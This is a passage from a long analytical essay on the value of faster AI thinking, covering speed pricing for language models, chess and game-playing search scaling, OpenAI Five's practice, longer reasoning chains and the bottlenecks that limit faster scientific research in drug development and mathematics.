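| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 8 | 6 | 48 | 6.7 |

Opus 4.8 in fast mode writes 2.5 times as many tokens per hour as at standard speed, and each token costs twice as much, so an hour of output costs five times as much. That is 400% more money for 150% more speed, or about 2.7% more for each 1% of added speed. An hour of continuous output from GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $1.60 at standard speed and $76 on Ultrafast.

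The true premium may be higher than the table shows, because providers advertise these speeds as maximums. The prices also reflect a provider's capacity, how many customers it wants and its hardware costs. The price of Anthropic's fast mode fell by two thirds while the advertised speed-up stayed the same, so the first price was probably a poor guide to the long-run cost of speed. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, sets Ultrafast for its newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard price until the end of February 2027, and six times after that.

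Customers who can wait pay less, but the discounts are modest compared with the premiums for speed. OpenAI discounts some requests by 30% if the customer allows two hours for the answer, and by 40% for eight hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50% discount for batch jobs. Waiting hours instead of minutes thus saves at most half the price, while getting an answer eight times sooner costs six times as much.

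### From tokens per second to a speed-up factor

The simplest way to turn tokens per second into k is to compare the model with a person talking. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second is 15 times faster.

| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, standard | 44 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 16 |
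| Claude Fable 5, standard | 68 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 350 | 105 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 300 |

Each standard speed in the table is a fast service's top speed divided by how many times faster it is advertised to be. The figure for Fable 5, an Anthropic model, relies on a comparison by Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), which puts Ultrafast at 11 times the speed of Fable 5. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives almost the same standard speed, 68.2 tokens a second, for Opus 4.6. To match Hanson's typical em at k = 1,000, a model would have to write about 3,300 tokens a second, more than four times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast.

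Speaking speed overstates how fast people produce finished text. Someone who completes 1,000 words of a report in an eight-hour day averages one token every 22 seconds. A model that produced an equally good report at 50 tokens a second would be about a thousand times faster, so the multiple of 15 can badly understate k.

Hidden reasoning has the opposite effect, because many models write long notes to themselves before they answer. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of notes and then a 1,000-token answer at 50 tokens a second, the user waits 200 seconds and effectively gets five tokens a second, only 1.5 times the rate of speech. The length of these notes depends on the model and its settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would shorten a task even if the model wrote no faster.

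Whole tasks are a better basis for k because they also include waiting and mistakes. Suppose a programming job takes a person two hours. A model writes 20,000 tokens for it, including its reasoning, and waits five minutes for tests to run. At 50 tokens a second, an attempt takes about 12 minutes. If half the attempts fail and the model starts over each time, the job takes 23 minutes on average and k is about 5. At 700 tokens a second, the writing takes 29 seconds, but the tests still take five minutes. The average falls to 11 minutes and k rises to about 11, so writing 14 times faster roughly doubles the speed of the job.

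That example assumes the tests catch every failure. If a person has to find the mistakes by reading, the job will take longer and writing speed will matter even less.

Providers have run into the same limit. Techzine reports that when OpenAI launched Codex-Spark, it also cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80% and halved the wait for the first token. Anthropic's fast mode mainly speeds up the tokens after the first, so it does little for short answers.

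OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is making it possible to do this several times during the working day. If that meant four rounds a day instead of one, the whole research workflow would go four times faster, with a model that writes up to 14 times faster. However, OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no measured times.

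### One fast mind or many slow copies

For the price of running one copy of GPT-6.1 Sol on Ultrafast for an hour, a buyer could run 48 copies at standard speed, which together would write six times as many tokens. The 48 copies are the better purchase for work that divides easily, such as summarising thousands of separate documents.

Whether one Ultrafast copy or many standard copies will finish a job first depends on how much of the work is serial, meaning that it can't be split among copies. Suppose writing takes up all of the job's time and a share s of it is serial. If one standard copy needs an hour, the Ultrafast copy needs an eighth of an hour. Standard copies need at least s hours, however many of them share the rest. The Ultrafast copy therefore always finishes first if s is more than an eighth, but if s is less than that, enough standard copies will finish sooner, at a sixth of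 the price.

The buyer can also mix the two, because speed is set per request. If a fifth of the job is serial, the buyer can run that part on Ultrafast and divide the rest among 48 standard copies. The job then takes 2.5 minutes instead of an hour and costs twice as much as it would on one standard copy. Running the whole job on Ultrafast would take 7.5 minutes and cost six times as much as one standard copy.

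These figures assume that dividing the work among copies adds no overhead. In practice, each copy needs to read the background material, two copies may do the same work, and something has to combine their results. The overhead is likely to be larger in research, where one copy's next step often depends on what another has just found.

Running several copies at once can also reduce the delay from mistakes. If each attempt at a job has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, five copies have a 97% chance of at least one success. They cost five times as much as one attempt, which is still less than a single attempt on Ultrafast. But the buyer needs a cheap way to recognise the successful attempt, and copies of the same model may well all make the same mistake.

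Speed is easiest to justify when a person is waiting. GPT-6.1 Sol takes almost eight minutes to write 20,000 tokens at standard speed and about one minute on Ultrafast. The faster answer costs a dollar more and saves 400 seconds, so it is worth buying if the person has nothing else to do and their time is worth more than $9 an hour. If the model also has to read 200,000 tokens of new material, which also costs more on Ultrafast, the break-even wage rises to $27 an hour. Many programmers earn more than that, but some would spend the eight minutes on other work.

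Erdil estimates the value of speed from the speeds and prices that providers of open models chose in 2024. These fit his model best if a token's value rises with about the cube of its speed. A token delivered eight times as fast would then be worth about 512 times as much, and nearly every customer should be glad to pay six times the price for it. That can't be true of jobs that run unattended. According to The Decoder, Anthropic recommended the standard speed for long autonomous runs and batch work when it launched its fast mode.

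## Games, where the value of thinking time and fast practice has been measured

A price list shows how much speed costs, but not how much the extra thinking is worth. That is easiest to measure in games, because every game has a clear result and a computer can play thousands overnight. A faster player can think longer about each move or practice more before the match.

### Thinking longer about each move

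Chess ratings use the Elo scale, which depends only on results. An average club player has about 1,500 points, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The difference between two players' ratings, d, predicts the stronger player's score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. Over 100 games, equally rated players each expect to score 50 points, and a player rated 70 points above the opponent expects to score 60.

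*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times more computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because programmers also found better methods during those six decades. The paper mentions a study in which a modern program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov.

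Each doubling of speed adds a similar number of points because the number of positions grows exponentially with each move a program looks ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from. The standard search method skips lines of play that can't change the decision, which at best cuts the 35 to about its square root, or six. Looking one move further ahead then takes six times as much work. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that one extra move of depth was worth about 200 points. Doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 6 of a move, or just under 0.4, which is worth about 77 points.

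The gain from extra thinking time shrinks as play gets stronger. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* pitted each of two strong programs against copies of itself that had different amounts of time.

| Thinking time | Komodo Dragon 2.5: points gained | Expected score | Stockfish 14: points gained | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | 55 | 58% | 37 | 55% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 47 | 57% | 35 | 55% |
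| 4 to 8 seconds | 44 | 56% | 15 | 52% |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 34 | 55% | 27 | 54% |

Matches between copies of one program tend to exaggerate the value of extra time, so the gains against other opponents may be smaller still. Stockfish's last two figures are probably out of order by chance. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses a much higher figure from Stockfish's developers, which works out at 99 points per doubling. The developers mostly test with very fast games, which probably explains much of the difference. Blass claims in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, on a chess programming forum, that the best programs now gain almost nothing from a doubling, but he gives no data.

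Part of the decline is due to the rules of chess. Very strong programs often draw with each other, and many experts believe perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that draws compress the rating scale. A program can therefore find better moves but gain few rating points.

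What a player already knows can matter more than how much it searches. Silver and colleagues' program AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, but AlphaZero didn't lose any of their 100 games. The two ran on different hardware, so they didn't use equal amounts of computation. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using a neural network that was rated 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, was rated 2,873 with 100,000 searches, which is 241 points below the larger network with 10,000, although each search takes less computation on the smaller network.

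There is less evidence about people. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied exhibitions in which Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents simultaneously, and found that he performed only about 100 points below his tournament rating. If playing six opponents cut his time per move to a sixth, he lost about 39 points for each halving of his time. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003), however, found that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes in rapid games than at normal tournament speed.

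*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) gives the standard tournament allowance as 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, with more time after move 40. This averages two and three-quarter minutes per move for the first 40 moves, or 46 subjective hours per move for a grandmaster running at k = 1,000. A thousandfold increase in thinking time is about ten doublings. At 39 rating points per doubling, the fast grandmaster would gain 390 points and expect to score about 90% against the same person at normal speed. The true figure is probably lower, because each further doubling would add less for people too.

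### Trading search for training

A computer can also do its work before the game, by training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well training and computation during the game substitute for each other in Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by AlphaZero's method, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 points, until the program played perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago.

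Jones then varied how much the networks searched during a game. With ten times more training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Training has to happen only once, but the program has to search at every move, so the best balance depends on how much it will play. If T is the original cost of training and R is the cost of all later search, the extra training is worthwhile when

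10T + R/15 < T + R

which is true when R is more than about 9.6 times T. A program that will play only a few games should search more, and one that will play millions should train more. The exchange stops working once there is no search left to remove.

In Jones's experiments with the game Hex, a program with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of its games. The same happens in a simple lottery where each player draws as many random numbers as its computing power allows and the highest number wins. In that lottery, a thousand slow copies that draw one number each do exactly as well as one mind that draws a thousand, provided somebody can recognise the highest. Jones accepts that the match between Hex and the lottery may be a coincidence. If it isn't, much of the apparent value of thinking faster comes from trying more options, which slow copies can also do.

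A rating point in chess has no comparable price, but outside games a small improvement can be worth a lot of money. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times more computing power improved three-day weather forecasts by a third of a degree. They cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, so even that improvement could pay for a large computer.

### Centuries of practice in a day

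The best-known test of accelerated practice used Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base in a match lasting about 45 minutes. OpenAI built a team of five neural networks, called OpenAI Five, which started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. OpenAI (2018) reported that the team was playing 180 years of Dota 2 every day. By April 2019, when it beat the world champions 2–0, it had played about 45,000 years, according to OpenAI (2019). It trained for 180 days spread over ten months, averaging 250 years of play per training day.

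OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told PCGamesInsider.biz that a human professional needs up to 20,000 hours of practice, while BGR reported his estimate as at least 12,000. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of practice amount to 394 million hours, which is 20,000 to 33,000 times as much.

Some of that practice was on versions of the game and the program that OpenAI later changed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a second training run that used only the final version. It took two months and a fifth of the first run's computing power, and the new team won over 98% of its games against the old one. If the new team also needed only a fifth of the play, it still practised about 4,000 times as much as a person who needs 20,000 hours.

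People learn much more from each game than OpenAI Five did, partly because they can learn from other people. One of OpenAI Five's strategies, which it had to discover by playing, was to give up its own safer side of the map in exchange for control of the opponents'. A professional commentator known as Blitz said he learned this strategy only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it.

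These centuries of practice came from running many games at once. Berner and colleagues explain that each game ran at about half its normal speed, because the computers could then run slightly more than twice as many games simultaneously. Each copy of the team therefore played more slowly than a human would, and OpenAI needed about 180,000 games in progress at any moment to get through 250 years of play a day.

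However, part of the learning was serial, because the system adjusted the networks using recent games, and the adjusted networks then played the next ones. Using eight times as much play for each adjustment made early training only about 2.5 times faster. Training on data from networks that were a few minutes out of date slowed learning considerably. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so OpenAI aimed to use each piece about once.

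The game also scored the play automatically. OpenAI rewarded the networks for winning and for signs of progress, such as killing opponents and collecting gold. When it rewarded only wins in a simpler one-against-one version, the network learned about ten times more slowly and reached only semi-professional level. The full team could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI tried to extend this to 25, but the team didn't reach professional level with them in time for the championship match.

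AlphaZero gained practice quickly by playing fast and by running many copies at once. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, spending 40 milliseconds on each move, about 4,000 times faster than a person in a tournament. A game of 80 moves lasted about three seconds, so more than 4,000 games must have been running at once. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and roughly 19 million games. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about a hundredth as many. Further practice brought smaller gains, and *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaZero improved very little late in its training.

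### Longer reasoning in language models

Since OpenAI retired OpenAI Five in 2019, much of the research on thinking time has moved to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning instead of letting it finish. Its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 50% to 57%, only two more correct answers out of 30. The gains then levelled off, and too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops.

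Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, 2025) found that some models became less accurate the longer they reasoned about simple counting questions with irrelevant details added. A language model that has misunderstood a question may spend the extra time building on its mistake, whereas a chess program can usually rely on a sound way of comparing positions.

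For the same amount of computation, one long chain of reasoning may be better or worse than many short ones, depending on the problem. Michael Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, had models answer the same question several times and found that the shortest chain was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. This supports running several chains at once and taking a vote among the first to finish. It doesn't prove that cutting a chain short would improve it, because a model that has gone wrong may write more while trying to recover.

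Parallel chains are much less useful for serial problems. In *Let Me Think!*, Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025) studied problems such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They proved that for some of these problems, matching one long chain would take exponentially many short ones. A buyer who can't tell which kind of problem they have could start with several short chains and pay for a long one if the answers disagree.

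The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may stop improving at a different point. Training can also replace some of the reasoning, as it replaced search in Hex. The shorter outputs that OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 may be an example.

### Practice outside a simulator, and a dog's mind at high speed

OpenAI warned in 2019 that learning from such large amounts of experience could be impractical outside a game or simulation. It had trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, and the hand then worked on real objects, so the simulator doesn't have to be perfect. But many kinds of work have no simulator that is even nearly accurate. Suppose a machine needed 45,000 years of practice to learn to negotiate contracts with people. If a thousand companies let it practise in real meetings around the clock, it would still need 45 years, however fast it thought between meetings.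 The machine would also have trouble judging how well it had done, since a contract that looks good when both sides sign it may turn out badly ten years later.

This comparison may be too pessimistic for a machine that has learned a lot from human writing, because it wouldn't have to start with random moves. It could also rehearse against a model of the other side. That would help only to the extent that the model behaved like a real negotiator, and rehearsing faster would not correct the model's mistakes.

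Speed may also fail to help a mind that cannot use the extra time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-level mind that merely ran fast "weakly superhuman", and thought that a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different.

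A chess program designed by Alan Turing shows the dog's limitation on a smaller scale. No computer could run it at the time, so someone had to work through its calculations by hand, which took 15 to 30 minutes per move. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern computer would need less than five milliseconds, making it at least 180,000 times faster. The program looks only two moves ahead, so the faster computer chooses the same moves sooner. If a programmer let it look further ahead, the extra speed could improve its play. Chess has a finite number of positions, so such a program could even play perfectly given enough time, though no real computer is anywhere near fast enough. Nobody knows of a similar change that would let a dog turn a thousand years into human insight.

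Unlike the dog, people can write down what they learn, teach it to others and invent new methods of thinking. One participant in an online debate, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, objected that human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years although brains had not become any faster. That counts against treating speed as the main source of progress, but it also shows how much minds of ordinary human ability can achieve if they have time and can build on each other's work. An emulated mathematician who spent a million subjective years on one field would start with those human abilities. The dog comparison would apply only to problems that need a kind of insight people don't have.

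## Scientific research by a mind thousands of times faster

Arguments that science could go much faster usually start with hardware. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler estimated that an electronic counterpart of the brain could think roughly a million times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave the same figure in 2008. He pointed out, as Hanson later did, that nerve signals travel far more slowly than physics allows.

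In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which go through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. He uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, he writes, such a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

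At k = 10,000, a four-hour afternoon holds 4.6 subjective years. But a chemistry thesis requires chemical reactions as well as thinking time, and the reactions would take as long as before. To the same mind, a teacup falling from a table would seem to take more than an hour to reach the floor.

### Why fast components don't guarantee fast thought

Comparing a neuron with a transistor gives a speed-up factor only if one transistor cycle does the work of one step of a neuron. For a computer that simulates a brain,

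k = fP / (rNc)

The speedup k is Pf/(Nrc), where P is the number of processors, f is the cycles each completes per second, N is the number of neurons, r is the steps each neuron takes per second, and c is the cycles needed to simulate one step. With one processor per neuron and one cycle per step, k is f/r, which is ten million in Bostrom's comparison. If a step takes 10,000 cycles, as Hanson assumed, k falls to 1,000. If each processor also has to simulate a thousand neurons, k is 1. Hanson still got a million because he assumed circuits more than 300 times faster than a processor running at two billion cycles per second.

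Language models can produce text much more slowly than the switching speed of their hardware suggests. The Nvidia chip in Erdil's example completes more than a billion cycles a second, but a model running on it generates text for a single user only about 14 times faster than a person speaks. A comparison of switching speeds leaves out the time the chip spends fetching the model's weights from memory.

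The hardware argument shows that physics doesn't limit thought to the speed of neurons. It doesn't give a value of k for any machine people know how to build, and it has no bearing on how much of science consists of thinking.

### How much a mind can learn from little data

Slow experiments would matter little if most discoveries only required better thinking about existing data. Yudkowsky argues for something close to this in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about a civilisation of very clever people. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that gives them one bit a second. After a month and a half they have a grid of 4.2 million bits, and the next grid doesn't arrive for ten years. In the meantime they work out that the grid may show objects in a five-dimensional space, and by the third grid they have a good theory of how the objects move. The senders are slow-witted aliens running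 the human universe as a simulation. The people break out of it within three alien days, which are half a billion years for the people, so k is about 60 billion.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist calls this claim wrong, or at least misleading.

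Three frames could establish little. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the mind would need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's would be much harder. An apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres between the first and third frames of an ordinary video. The two theories' predictions for that distance differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom, while one pixel might cover half a millimetre.

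Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that it gives no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. For practical purposes, the webcam's bits are uncorrelated with whether Newtonian mechanics or general relativity is right. A fast thinker might come up with general relativity while watching the apple, but it would need other observations, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, to find out whether the theory was right.

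The people in the story also rely on other people's experiments. They learn a great deal from the aliens' physics papers, and to build anything they have to send orders to alien laboratories and pay someone to mix the vials. At k = 60 billion, a one-day delivery would keep them waiting more than 160 million years.

Sandberg's essay on fast computation considers limits on sensing and acting as well as on thinking. Measuring a weak signal takes time because random error falls only with the square root of the number of readings averaged. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as long, however fast the mind reading the instrument. Acting faster is difficult because matter has inertia. A robot arm that moved a test tube in a thousandth of the usual time would need to accelerate it a million times as much. Smaller equipment helps because samples travel shorter distances, but a cell that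 takes a day to divide will still take a day. A mind at k = 1,000 would wait 2.7 subjective years for each division.

### A century of biology in five to ten years

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tries to estimate how much such limits would hold back a very capable AI. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He bases that speed on the language models of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20.

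Amodei asks how much a task gains from extra intelligence when everything else stays the same, and names five things that limit the gain:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- Some systems are chaotic. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.
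- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the need to avoid harm.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

Amodei still expects large gains in biology, because he thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. One example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method that uses part of bacteria's immune system. Scientists had known about the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. He adds that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill is scarcer than laboratory time. He guesses that with much more talent, these discoveries would come at least ten times as often, giving 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

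CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks that a faster mind could have made discoveries sooner. In hindsight it is easy to pick out discoveries that somebody could have made earlier, but a faster mind would also have had to test the ideas that looked equally promising in the 1980s and then failed in the laboratory.

Amodei is very sceptical that biology could make a century of progress in one year, though he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten. Both would mean progress at 100 times the normal rate or more, but he treats them differently because of delays. If each discovery in a chain of eight needs a year of experiments, the chain can't fit into one year at any value of k. It can fit into a decade, and hundreds of other chains can run alongside it.

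In the LessWrong forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter doubts that anyone can be confident these bottlenecks are unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to get around many of them eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. His estimate, which he describes as a guess, therefore depends on how soon those methods arrive.

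### A century of progress across all fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate how much extra research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = αS^λ / A^β

A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research effort, and α is a constant. With λ set at 0.75, a hundred times more effort speeds up research only about 30 times, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's results. β, set at 2.4, accounts for each advance making the next one harder to find.

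MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that on the present path research effort grows 4% a year and technology 1.25%. For technology to advance ten times faster for a decade, effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. It then has to grow 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Over the decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. They think AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

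Making researchers faster has an advantage over adding more of them. Researchers working side by side can duplicate each other's work, but if every researcher, instrument and experiment ran k times faster, the same discoveries would arrive k times sooner. If k is added to the equation in this way, it would have to start at 10 and rise to about 110 by the end of the decade, instead of effort increasing 620-fold. However, nobody knows how to speed up instruments and experiments that much, and speeding up only the thinking gains less.

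To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If P stays fixed, C has to jump by a factor of 80 at the start and then grow by 57% a year, for a total increase of about 7,000-fold over the decade. They allow for a 10,000-fold increase, far below the ten million in their conservative scenario.

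This formula rests on the generous assumption that enough cognitive work can make up for any shortage of equipment. It implies that a laboratory with a thousandth of its equipment could get as much done as before if it had 19 times as much thinking. That is hard to believe if the laboratory has only one microscope left out of a thousand. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers with abundant thinking time would plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data and replace many experiments with simulations. These measures would get more out of the equipment, though probably not without limit.

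They also give a less favourable model in a footnote, where extra researchers first take on the work that is easiest to divide. Each addition therefore helps less, and the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times more effort then makes technology grow about 13 times faster. This model leaves out the fact that discoveries get harder to make, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade becomes unclear once that is included.

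They argue that even if medicine made no progress, fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could raise the average across fields to a century's worth. Their prediction therefore differs from Amodei's, since it could come true without a single new drug. This average may also overstate the effect on the economy, because a field whose products become very cheap can shrink as a share of what people spend.

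### Whether a tenth of science is serial insight

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) arrives at a tenfold speed-up with a different argument. It treats a task as a long series of decisions, some of them novel, meaning that an AI can't reliably predict what the person in charge would want. That person has to make the novel decisions and check the rest. A better AI needs less help with each decision, but a task twice as large still takes about twice as much human effort.

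Liang supposes that roughly 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is serial insight, where each idea depends on understanding the results of the last. By Amdahl's law, speeding up the routine work can then make science at most ten times faster, which he calls consistent with Amodei's five to ten years. But Liang describes only a tenfold speed-up of the routine work as plausible. That would make science as a whole 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress would take 19 years.

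The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. A share of 5% would allow a century of progress in five years, and a share of 20% would allow it in twenty. All three works mention a factor of about ten, but this adds little support because Liang chose his share with Amodei's estimate in mind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse started from a century in a decade and worked out what it would take.

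Some evidence suggests that AI research is especially weak in its ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 economics papers written by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. Language models rated the ideas and the execution separately. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, so ideas made up 71% of the combined gap. Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both.

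This measures the quality of ideas, not how long they take to come up with, so it can't confirm a share of 10%. A good research question may occur to someone in a minute or after ten years. The comparison was also uneven, because the human papers had already passed review at selective journals. All the AI papers came from one project, and 74% used the same statistical method.

Even if the share were right, it would limit a fast mind only if the insight had to come from people thinking at ordinary speed. Liang accepts that a system thinking 100 times faster could produce a year's worth of serial insight in a few days.

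In science, a fast mind is more likely to be slowed by the work that Liang counts as routine, such as running assays (laboratory tests of what a substance does) and screening chemical compounds. Laboratories can run more of these at once, but each one still takes a certain time. Liang leaves physical delays out of his model and notes that they may matter more than thinking in drug discovery.

### A drug project at k = 10 and k = 1,000

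Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop: three years of thought, then two of laboratory and animal work, then five of clinical trials and official review. These round numbers are illustrative. The last column assumes that better planning halves the laboratory work and that the trials and review take only a year, about what Amodei expects for a drug that works very well.

| | Human speed | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000, with faster tests |
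|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | 3 years | 3.6 months | 1.1 days | 1.1 days |
| Laboratory and animal work | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Trials and review | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| Total | 10 years | 7.3 years | 7.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Speed-up of the whole project | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Raising k from 10 to 1,000 brings the drug forward by less than four months. Faster tests bring it forward by another five years. At k = 1,000, the mind spends three subjective years thinking about the drug and, without faster tests, 7,000 waiting for results.

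Extra thought can shorten the trials by producing a better drug. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and points out that regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough.

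Some drug trials take years however well the drug works, because measuring five-year survival means following patients for five years. Amodei expects AI-assisted biology to double the human lifespan, but adds that people might not yet know it had done so at the end of the five to ten years his forecast covers. Researchers could get an earlier answer from a blood marker that predicts lifespan, but they would first need long-term data to show that the marker was reliable.

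Failure makes the delays longer. If each candidate drug has a one in ten chance of success and takes seven years to test, trying candidates one after another would take 70 years on average. Testing 22 at once would give a 90% chance of at least one success within seven years. A fast mind could easily design all 22, and could use its thousands of subjective years of waiting to plan many other projects. How many of them went ahead would depend on the supply of laboratories, money and trial volunteers.

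### Mathematics, where almost nothing has to wait

A mathematician needs no cell cultures or patients, and each step of a proof can begin as soon as the previous one is finished. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists several results that AI systems produced in 2026. One is a proof that constructs a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, break down after a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. The report also lists hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

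That batch contained 722 manuscripts, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). If each ran to 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute could read them all in about 480 hours, but checking a proof takes much longer than reading it. At 40 hours each, checking the batch would take one specialist about 16 working years. Hard proofs can take longer still. Twelve referees spent several years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, and said only that they were 99% certain it was correct.

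Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check. An AI that writes its proofs in Lean from the start avoids most of that delay. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that usually takes far less reading than the proof would.

Suppose a theorem takes a person 1,000 hours to prove and a referee 40 hours to check. At k = 10, the total falls from 1,040 hours to 140, a speed-up of 7.4. At k = 1,000 it falls to 41 hours, a speed-up of 25, and the referee accounts for 40 of those hours. If a program checks the proof and a person spends two hours on the statement, the total is about three hours and the speed-up is almost 350. Going from k = 10 to k = 1,000 therefore helps mathematics a great deal, while it saved the drug project less than four months.

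Proofs that haven't been formalized still need referees, and OpenAI warned that the unformalized results in its batch could contain errors. A fast mind could build on the formalized proofs to prove further theorems before anyone had read those proofs. Mathematicians who wanted to understand or use the new theorems would still have to learn them at human speed.

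## An AI laboratory staffed by fast AI researchers

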